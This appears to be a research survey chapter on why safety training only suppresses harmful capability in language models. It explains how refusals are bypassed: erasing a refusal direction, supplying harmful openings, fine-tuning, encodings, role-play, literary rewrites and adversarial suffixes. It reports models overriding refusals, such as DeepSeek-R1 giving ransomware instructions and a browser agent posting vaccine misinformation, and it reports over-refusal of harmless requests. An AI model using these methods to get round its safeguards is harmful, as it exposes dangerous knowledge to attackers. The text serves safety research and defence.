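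One can treat such a list as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes across the list, with some numbers going up and others down in set proportions. Researchers have found directions that correspond to recognisable properties of a text, such as its sentiment, language or topic. If $\hat r$ is a direction of length one and $x$ is an activation, the dot product gives the amount of the property in $x$:

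$$\hat r\cdot x=\sum_i \hat r_i x_i$$

In two dimensions, with $\hat r=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the activation $(3,\,1)$ contains 2.6 units of the property and $(4,\,-3)$ contains none. Researchers can also increase or decrease this amount while the model runs. If the model's behaviour then changes, the direction affects that behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

### Toxic language after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced what DPO did to abusive language in GPT-2 medium. They concentrated on the part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of thousands of small units, or neurons. Its output is a sum over them:

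$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which determines the activations it responds to, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the running total. The function $g$ turns the match between key and activation into a strength $m_i$, which is close to zero for most neurons on any given input.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, the researchers trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's activations for about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. It was right 94% of the time on comments it had not seen, and its weights gave a direction for toxicity. The researchers then picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to that direction. Some promoted swear words, and others promoted insults such as "idiots" or "losers". On 1,199 sentence openings chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, GPT-2's average toxicity score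 was 0.453. Subtracting the value vector of one of these neurons from the final activations cut the score to 0.305.

DPO did better still, bringing the score down to 0.208 after training on 24,576 pairs of polite and toxic continuations that the researchers had prepared. Yet the parameters hardly changed. Cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, was above 0.99 between every parameter vector before training and its counterpart afterwards, including the toxic neurons' keys and values. DPO made tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, which together pushed the activations out of the region where the toxic neurons respond. Lee and colleagues call this push an offset, and suspect that the KL penalty favours it by discouraging large changes.

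High similarity is weak evidence by itself, because light training might leave the parameters near their starting point whatever it taught. Stronger evidence comes from adjusting only seven of the toxic neurons in the trained model, which raised its toxicity score to 0.458, about its level before DPO, without reducing its general fluency. An adjustment this small could not have taught the model abusive vocabulary, so that vocabulary must have survived the training.

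In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) dispute part of this account. They used activation patching on GPT-2 medium and three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took each model as it was before DPO, set chosen neurons to their average strengths after DPO, and measured how much of the fall in toxicity this reproduced. If DPO worked mainly by quietening the toxic neurons, patching those neurons should have reproduced most of the fall. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of it in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

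The rest of the effect was spread across the network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons shifted towards less toxicity and the others shifted towards more, so DPO's net effect was the difference between two large opposing sums. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether their values pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether they were positively or negatively active before training. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

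The main point still holds after this correction, because Yang's team also found the neurons' values almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. But the correction makes the toxic regions look harder to remove. Lee's team had wondered whether developers could eliminate them by training only the weights responsible for them. If those neurons account for 3% of DPO's effect in a model like Llama, training them alone might achieve little.

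### A direction for refusal

Abusive language is partly a matter of style, and a model might store dangerous knowledge differently. A second line of research concerns refusal itself. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found one direction that largely controlled refusal.

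The evidence comes from experiments that erased the direction from the models' activations or added it. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Erasing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers instead, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

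Erasing the direction barely changed scores on most other tests. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of academic knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2.3 points for Llama-3 70B. The researchers suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

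This is stronger evidence than the toxicity work that safety training suppresses dangerous knowledge rather than removing it. Erasing a direction gives a model no new information, so if the model then provides dangerous instructions, it already had the knowledge behind them. The finding isn't limited to preference training. The Qwen and Yi models in the study had been aligned by fine-tuning without preference optimisation, and they also had such a direction.

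Removing the direction does not always stop a model from refusing. When Arditi and colleagues repeated the test on a different set of 159 harmful requests and left each developer's default system prompt in place, Qwen 72B answered 78% of them, but Llama-2 70B answered only 4%. Without its system prompt, Llama-2 70B answered 63%. The Llama-2 models could therefore still refuse in response to written instructions after the direction was removed, and further tests suggested that the wording of those instructions did not fully explain this. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means. It might represent refusal itself, or harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse.

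### One direction or several

Researchers examined both doubts in 2025. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main papers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal depends on what they call concept cones, in which several directions each control refusal and so do mixtures of them. This gives an infinite family of directions instead of one. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and a different one for refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction intact, so the model's activations still marked the request as harmful while it answered.

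That separation may resolve an older disagreement. Arditi's team found that an adversarial suffix, a string of text that a computer search designs to defeat refusals, strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that such suffixes hardly changed the representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, although Arditi's result comes from one suffix and one model.

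*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, missing capabilities and unclear requests. Each kind has its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety-related directions lie closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The proposed explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features specific to each kind shape how the model refuses. Parts of the refusal mechanism remain after researchers erase a direction.

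Removing a single direction can thus disable most refusals, even if that direction is not the only thing that produces them. A developer who protected only that direction might leave others open to attack. The number of directions matters less for whether the model keeps its harmful abilities, because all these accounts treat refusal as separable from the underlying knowledge, and none found that the knowledge was gone.

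### Alignment a few tokens deep

The same separation shows in the text that models write. A language model produces an answer token by token, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product. If $y_{\le k}$ stands for its first $k$ tokens and $y_{>k}$ for the rest, then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_{\le k}\mid x)\;\pi(y_{>k}\mid x,\,y_{\le k})$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model very unlikely to begin one. Once begun, the model would finish the answer as readily as before. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment and argue that it describes the chat models of the time.

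The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers wrote the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The model had learned from pretraining that text beginning with an apology or a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers simply by making the model start with such a phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

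The researchers then measured how much the safety-trained models differed from their pretrained versions at each position in a harmful answer. They gave both versions the same instruction and the same harmful text up to that point, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Because the comparison starts from the pretrained model, it includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

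Qi and colleagues give a reason for each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write sample answers don't start with a few lines of bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever generates a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

DPO trains on complete rejected answers, but its loss depends only on the total margin. A margin of 20 cuts a pair's weight in training to about a quarter of its initial value, and five opening tokens could supply that margin alone if each became about 55 times less likely. Training would then put little pressure on the other tokens. This is an extreme case, and in practice DPO also suppresses later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at each position, and standard DPO had an average effect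 of 3.3 between the 20th and 100th tokens. A method that introduces the training data in stages raised this to 9.0, and the resulting models better resisted attacks that bypass the opening.

If alignment is shallow, a model should continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered harmfully when it wrote its own opening. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases after five tokens and 57.0% after 40.

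As a remedy, the researchers trained the model further on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered under each attack, with separate rows where they used more than one set of requests.

| Attack | Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | After the remedy |
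|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The remedy made the model only slightly less useful, lowering its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions from 51.8% to 49.5%. It worked best against supplied openings, which closely resemble its training examples, but suffixes still succeeded nearly one time in five. Shallow safety training therefore explains a good part of the weakness to suffixes, but apparently not all of it.

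A model's internal state can still register harm long after its behaviour has stopped reflecting it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes tests that interrupt a harmful response with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the longer the response had run, while those at the response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. This fits Zhao's finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The training has connected the detection of harm to refusal mainly at the start of an answer.

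### The safety gap

If safety training leaves dangerous abilities in place, removing refusals should expose more of these abilities in larger models, which contain more knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested this on Llama-3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. They compared each released model with versions whose refusals they had removed.

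The researchers measured knowledge and willingness separately. To measure knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. They counted whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so even a model inclined to refuse gave one. To measure willingness, they used a language model to generate over 1,100 openly dangerous requests and an automated judge to decide whether each response complied.

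On the biology questions, Llama-3 scores rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals did not significantly change them. But it raised compliance with dangerous biology requests from under 5% in most of the released models to as much as 95% in the unrestricted versions. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied much more often even as released.

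Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by its compliance rate to get what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the unrestricted model's product minus the released model's. This gap grows with model size because larger models know more. For example, if the unrestricted versions of the smallest and largest Llama models both complied 95% of the time, their products would be about 0.52 and 0.81, while a released model with 85% accuracy and 5% compliance would score 0.04. Among the released models, the product stayed roughly constant as size increased because refusal improved along with knowledge, so testing only those models would not reveal the growth in the unrestricted versions.

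The product is a crude measure. Random guessing on four options gives 25%, so a model that knew nothing but answered everything would score 0.25. Correcting for guessing turns the rise from 55% to 85% into one from 40% to 80%, so the measure understates how much faster the large models' real knowledge grows. It may also exaggerate the danger, because picking the right option is much easier than giving someone workable instructions, and a model may be less competent on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones that stand in for them. The researchers acknowledge this second problem, and also that two model families are too few to establish a general law.

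Removing refusals can also make a model's other answers worse. When the researchers removed them by retraining, a judge rated the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Erasing the refusal direction instead caused almost no drop.

### Refusals lost through further training

Inexpensive further training can remove most refusals, even when the data looks harmless. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, although Gemma's rate barely changed. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, found that the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered 59% and 70% of harmful test requests, respectively, after inexpensive further training on harmless-looking data.

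A company that offers customisation as a service can partly control this by inspecting the data, testing the resulting model and restricting what the training may change. Qi's team tried a restriction that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's. After training on openly harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the restriction and 88.9% without it. The restricted model still learned ordinary tasks almost as well.

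Developers have no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. They can't inspect what users train it on, make users keep a classifier running or withdraw the copies. A refusal rate measured at release therefore gives little information about what a determined user could get from the model. Dombrowski's team recommends that developers test open-weight models with their refusals removed, and found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so.

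Later training can hide safety behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied small models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. In one test, two of the models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of requests. Disabling the neurons most specific to reasoning made both models clearly safer, whereas disabling neurons at random did not. The researchers conclude that the reasoning training had masked the refusals without deleting them. Safety reminders in the prompt also helped, though they lowered mathematics scores. The reminders are weaker evidence than the experiment with disabled neurons, because a model might obey a reminder simply because it follows instructions.

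### From small open models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than today's best. Lee's team used a model from 2019, Qi's used models with about 7 billion parameters, and Arditi's used models with up to 72 billion. Outside researchers need the weights for this kind of work, and the leading companies don't release theirs. Arditi's team warns that its findings may not apply to larger or proprietary models. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show that refusals can be fragile in closed models too, but both are now well behind the best models, and researchers can't tell from a change in behaviour after retraining whether one direction or many had controlled refusal.

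The specific mechanisms are the least certain to carry over to current models. Shallow alignment was easy to see in models that opened nearly every refusal with one of a few set phrases. A current model may reason at length before it answers, and OpenAI now rewards safe completions that help with part of a request, so there may be no stock opening for the training to rely on. Developers have also known about these weaknesses since 2024 and may have trained against them.

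The finding that dangerous knowledge survives training is much more likely to hold for other models. It held for every model in the safety-gap study, up to 405 billion parameters, and developers have a reason to preserve that knowledge. The biology that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous overlaps heavily with the biology that vaccine researchers need, so preference training that erased it would make the model worse at the work its customers pay for. The most likely exceptions are models that never learned the most dangerous material because their developers kept it out of the pretraining data.

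## Why adversarial prompts get past the training

Erasing a refusal direction requires a model's weights, and retraining requires the weights or a customisation service. Most people who attack a chatbot have only the text box, which is often enough. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, through competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and they tested the idea by designing new attacks around each. Later researchers still build on this explanation.

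### When helpfulness competes with refusal

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These objectives are compatible on most prompts, but an attacker can write a prompt where they conflict, so that refusing would violate a harmless-looking instruction or be a very implausible continuation of the text.

Some jailbreaks tell the model how to begin its answer, and others forbid the wording that refusals normally use. These instructions are harmless in themselves, and training has taught the model to follow them. Once the model has started to comply, it tends to continue, because safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of a response. Many role-play attacks also exploit instruction-following, by giving the model detailed instructions for playing a character without rules.

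Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety testing to check that the content of the instruction mattered. GPT-4 answered seven of them when told to start with an agreeable opening, but only two when told to start with a neutral greeting. It answered eight when given rules that excluded the wording of refusals, and none when the researchers reversed the rules.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" traces the conflict between safety and a model's other goals to the training objective. InstructGPT's objective includes a KL penalty and a term for predicting pretraining text, so safety always competes with something else. The paper infers that a larger model trained in the same way would keep the weakness. This argument shows that the goals can conflict, but not that the others must override safety. In the reweighting formula for RLHF, a large enough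 reward gap between a refusal and a harmful answer outweighs any preference of the reference model, but it is hard to secure that gap on prompts that nobody anticipated.

### Abilities that reach further than the safety training

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read a cipher, a rare language or an obscure file format that never appears in the harmlessness data. If someone makes a harmful request in that form, the model can understand and follow it, but may not have learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. It explains attacks that encode or misspell a request, translate it, ask for an unusual output format or surround it with unrelated tasks.

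A more capable model can be harder to fool in some ways and open to attack in new ones. When requests were written in a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully only 3% of the time, because it usually couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered harmfully 34% of the time. But the most effective role-play script worked on 97% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 75% for GPT-4. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't block a harmful request in an encoding it can't read.

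A new setting can have the same effect without any disguise. In the talk *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents* at FAR.AI, Reddy (2025) described tests in which language models operated a web browser. One task was to post false claims about Covid-19 vaccines on a forum. Reddy said a chat model would normally refuse to help with that, but the same model did it when it had buttons to click. GPT-4o completed about 35% of the harmless tasks and nearly as large a share of the harmful ones. The 35% figure is low because such agents were poor at using browsers in early 2025.

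### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models available. When they made the 32 requests plainly, GPT-4 complied with one and Claude with none. Simple attacks worked on a fraction of the requests. Combinations that exploited both failure modes did much better, and the best worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For every request, at least one attack succeeded on each model. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, an attacker who could try the three best methods would have succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

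The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack without scoring its accuracy, so these figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much dangerous help they gave. Both models are long obsolete, but the lasting result is that two general ideas about training predicted which new attacks would work.

Claude's results also show the limits of training against known attacks. Every role-play attack failed on Claude, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing. But it was still vulnerable to the other families of attack.

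### Literary disguises in 2026

Newer models also have difficulty with unfamiliar forms. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from AILuminate, an established safety test, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles, including theological dispute and bureaucratic prose. They sent each prompt once, with no follow-up, to 31 models from the spring of 2026. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 37% to 65% depending on the style.

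The models differed enormously, as a selection shows:

| Model | All rewritten requests | Requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 90.7% |

Galisai and colleagues present this as a failure of "stylistic robustness", but the rewrites changed more than style. Each one also hid the aim and gave the model an interpretation task whose answer would contain the harmful content, so competing objectives are involved too. The benchmark has no version that changes only the style, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from style.

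The grading probably exaggerates the gap too. Three language models judged each response and were told to call it unsafe whenever they were uncertain. They would be uncertain more often about a half-fictional piece of literary analysis than about a plain refusal, so the instruction would mostly have raised the unsafe rate for rewritten prompts. But it would have to change a great many verdicts to explain the whole difference of about 50 points.

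The spread in the table is at least as informative as the average, because the prompts that defeated most models rarely worked on two others. Training may not account for all of that resistance, since the tests went through the companies' public interfaces, where classifiers may have blocked some answers.

### One forbidden word

Harm is hard to define, and Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their own crowdworkers' choices. Models might therefore fail under attack because nobody has told them clearly what to avoid. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removed that difficulty by forbidding outputs that contain the word "purple" and allowing all others. This rule resembles Korbak's example of a banned curse word.

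The researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three open chat models with about 7 billion parameters to answer without it. For DPO, they used pairs of answers with and without the word. For PPO, they gave every answer without the word a reward of 5 and every other answer 0, so the reward was always correct. Before training, the models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions. After DPO, all three avoided it on 100%, and after PPO, on 91% to 100%.

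Kim and colleagues then used the models' weights to search for adversarial suffixes. The trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time when these suffixes were attached to the questions. Training with a clear definition and perfect labels had given the models a perfect score on ordinary questions but almost no protection against an optimised attack.

Further DPO on prompts with such suffixes brought the rate back to 100%, even against new suffixes of the same kind. But when the researchers searched for suffixes against the retrained models, the rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. Training did make attacks harder. For one model, the search took 100 steps at first, about 500 after DPO and 2,300 after the second round of training.

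A safeguard has to define what is forbidden and enforce that definition on every prompt. In this experiment the definition was perfect, so the failure was entirely in enforcement. A program that searches each finished answer for "purple" and withholds any that contain it would enforce the rule however strange the prompt, because it checks the output and doesn't depend on how training generalises.

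Filtering a model's outputs for real harms still requires a definition of harm, which is hard to write. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier from a well-known jailbreak benchmark as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers on an ordinary reading test. Their attack assumed full access to small models, which users of a closed product don't have. The result shows that preference training can fail to enforce even a trivial rule, but it doesn't show how easily an outsider could break a frontier model.

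### Whether the training method matters

Preference training may still give more protection than supervised fine-tuning alone. Reddy, Nicholas Meade and Arkil Patel looked for universal triggers, single suffixes that work on many different requests. On Vicuna, which learned by imitating sample conversations, a search of a few steps produced a trigger with an attack success rate of about 60%. On Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B, which had also gone through preference training, triggers were hard to find and worked poorly. Triggers for models with only supervised fine-tuning often worked on other models of that type, but the researchers saw no such transfer between the preference-trained models.

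Reddy was cautious about naming preference training as the cause, because the preference-trained models had also been through extensive red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and developers train it on what they find. The Purple Problem suggests that red-teaming matters a good deal, since Kim's models had DPO without it and suffixes broke them after a somewhat longer search. Reddy also found Llama 3 easier to break than Llama 2, although Meta used preference training for both. The breadth of the safety data may well matter more than the choice of algorithm.

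A model without a universal trigger can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Suffixes often succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in tests by Qi and colleagues. Reddy's group found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, could write jailbreaks in ordinary language that worked on several other models. R1 itself hardly needed jailbreaking. When asked directly how to make money from ransomware, it wrote in its reasoning that this was a serious crime, then gave instructions with a warning.

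### Repeated attempts

An attacker doesn't need a reliable method, because one success may be enough. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.003$, as in the invented RLHF example, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 95%. On average, the first success takes $1/p$, or about 333 attempts.

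Real attempts are not independent, and repeating one prompt usually succeeds less often than this formula predicts. An average of 0.3% can hide large differences between requests. Suppose a tenth of requests have a 3% chance of success on each attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 0.3%, but 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen request have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, because nine requests in ten never work. At the extreme, a model set to always choose its most probable token gives essentially the same answer on every attempt.

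Changing the attack helps, but different attacks often fail on the same requests. On the 317 new requests, Wei's three best attacks failed on GPT-4 at rates of 7%, 14% and 14%. If those failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 0.14% of the requests, or less than one request. They failed together on about 4%, or roughly 13 requests. On Claude, the two attacks that worked failed together about as often as independence predicts. Role-play failed on Claude every time, so an attacker who kept trying new characters would have gained nothing.

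The formula can also underestimate attackers' chances because it treats their attempts as mechanical repeats with a fixed $p$, when attackers learn from failure. A skilled person who gets a firm refusal with one approach and a hesitant answer with another will pursue the second, so $p$ rises as they go.

### Theoretical limits

Several researchers have tried to prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Yotam Wolf and colleagues argue that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompts can still bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely.

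As a simplification, suppose a language model is a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, and uses the prompt as evidence about which of them is writing. If the odds of the bad writer start at 0.003 and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one, ten sentences multiply the odds by 1,024, to about 3 to 1. This argument holds only if the model contains a badly behaved component, weighs evidence in this way and keeps doing so as the prompt grows. A chat model that treats the user's text as someone else's words may not weigh it this way.

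People often overstate the result. In the comments on the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, one person described the result as proof that a suitable prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another objected that the existence of a harmful input doesn't make defence hopeless. Every encrypted file can be opened with its password, but the file is secure because finding the password takes too much computation.

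Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, take a statistical approach. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that training leaves the harmful ones possible, and that an attacker can change the query but not the concept. Their theorem puts the probability that a jailbreak exists at no less than

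$$1-\gamma_s\Big(1-\Phi\big(a+\sqrt{n-1}\;\epsilon\big)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is how far rewording can shift the model's distribution over them, and $a$ increases with the share of answers that are harmful. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how densely training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with an even spread. The probability is over the models that training might produce, not over an attacker's attempts.

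The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on $\gamma_s$. With $n=1{,}001$, $a=0$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, $\Phi$ is about 0.94. If $\gamma_s$ is 1, the theorem guarantees a jailbreak with a probability of at least 94%. If $\gamma_s$ is 20, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Safety training tries to concentrate models in the safest region, which raises $\gamma_s$, so the theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is stronger than the formula supports.

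The analysis did lead Su and colleagues to a useful change. The KL penalty ties the trained model to whatever the reference model would answer, even when the request is harmful. They keep the harmful prompt $x$ for the model in training but give the reference model a safer version $x_s$, for example with a reminder about ethical standards in front. The ideal solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

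In the invented example, the reference model complied nine times for each refusal. If the reminder reversed those odds, the trained model's odds of a harmful answer would fall by a factor of 81, from 0.003 to about 0.00004, but not to zero.

Su and colleagues applied the change to DPO and found a modest gain when they tested the model with plain requests and ten kinds of attack. The average success rate dropped from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, while a score for conversational quality fell from 6.8 to 6.6. When they added the reminder to harmless prompts as well, the model became less safe.

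Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the weakness in the network's structure. They treat the prompt as a point in a continuous space. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the prompt moves the model fastest from refusing to answering, and let $P_U\,g$ be the part of $g$ that changes how harmful the model takes the request to be. What remains is a refusal-escape direction:

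$$R=g-P_U\,g$$

If $g=(3,4)$ and only the first coordinate affects perceived harm, then $R=(0,4)$. An attacker who moves the prompt along the second coordinate pushes the model towards answering, even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

Removing every such direction would require some layers of the network to cancel contributions from other parts exactly. The functions involved are real-analytic, so, as with polynomials, their values in any small part of a connected region determine their values throughout it. Exact cancellation around harmful prompts would therefore also determine what the same layers do around harmless ones. If good answers to harmless prompts require something different, no setting of the parameters can do both, and the developer must give up some safety to keep the model useful.

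Chen and colleagues don't prove that any real model meets this condition, and they accept that weakening the directions may be enough in practice. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Adding blank placeholder tokens to harmful prompts exposed a strong escape direction, and successful jailbreaks moved the prompt largely along such directions. The first finding is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers used the prompt without the added tokens to identify the directions that affect perceived harm. Any sensitivity to the new tokens therefore counted as escape by definition.

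These theorems explain why a complete fix is hard to find within ordinary training. None of them establishes how hard it is to find an adversarial prompt, so the comparison with passwords remains a fair answer to all three.

### Whether the model learned a value

Some people see jailbreaks as evidence about what a model learns in training, as well as about its security. The forum post on inner misalignment takes this view. Inner misalignment means that a model trained towards one goal has learned another that produces the same behaviour on the training data. The rule against helping people do serious harm is simple, common in human writing and heavily reinforced, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow it. No labeller rewarded recipes for nerve agents. The post argues that if capable models easily absorbed human values, they would still follow this rule when a harmful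 request was translated or put in a different file format.

One reply is that a language model can imitate many personas, and some jailbreaks replace the helpful and harmless assistant with a different character, whose values were not the ones at issue. According to the post, however, safety depends on the whole system, including how easily someone can displace the assistant. That seems right for anyone relying on the product.

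Another commenter argued that some jailbreaks trick the assistant without corrupting it. The attacker invents circumstances in which helping would be the decent thing to do, and the model accepts a story that few people would believe. This trick works only on something that responds to moral reasons, so its success might suggest that the model has absorbed some morality. The argument fits invented emergencies but not requests written in a cipher, which don't mislead the model about the user's circumstances.

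In the Purple Problem, Kim's models learned to avoid the word "purple" on every ordinary question but produced it under attack. Poor generalisation was enough to cause this failure without any hidden goal of writing "purple", so a jailbreak doesn't by itself show that a model has a rival goal.

The post answers a similar objection by arguing that jailbroken models seem to recognise that a request is wrong and answer anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction and leave the harmfulness direction intact. But a broken connection between recognising harm and refusing would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no hidden aim. Jailbreaks are therefore good evidence that training has not instilled a general rule against helping with serious harm, but weak evidence about what, if anything, a model pursues instead.

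## How much effort a jailbreak takes, and how that is measured

The theorems about jailbreaks don't establish how hard one is to find, and much of the practical danger depends on that. A jailbreak that takes specialists a month to develop gives far fewer people access to a model's knowledge than one anybody can copy from a forum. Researchers have mostly reported attack success rates, which are easy to compute for many models at once. More recently, testers have also measured how many hours an expert needs and how much an automated search would cost.

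### What a success rate counts

A jailbreak's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model answers harmful requests when no jailbreak is used. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate test, therefore reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety score on plain requests and its score under publicly known jailbreaks. The gap can mislead if it is reported without the baseline. A system that answers 60% of plain harmful requests and 65% of jailbroken ones has a gap of 5 points, but it is much less safe than a system that goes from 1% to 20%, a gap of 19 points.

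The rate also depends on the grader. If a share $s$ of attacks really succeeds, the grader will on average report

$$\text{measured rate}=s\times\text{recall}+(1-s)\times\text{false positive rate}$$

Recall is the share of successful jailbreaks that the grader labels as successes, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it labels as successes.

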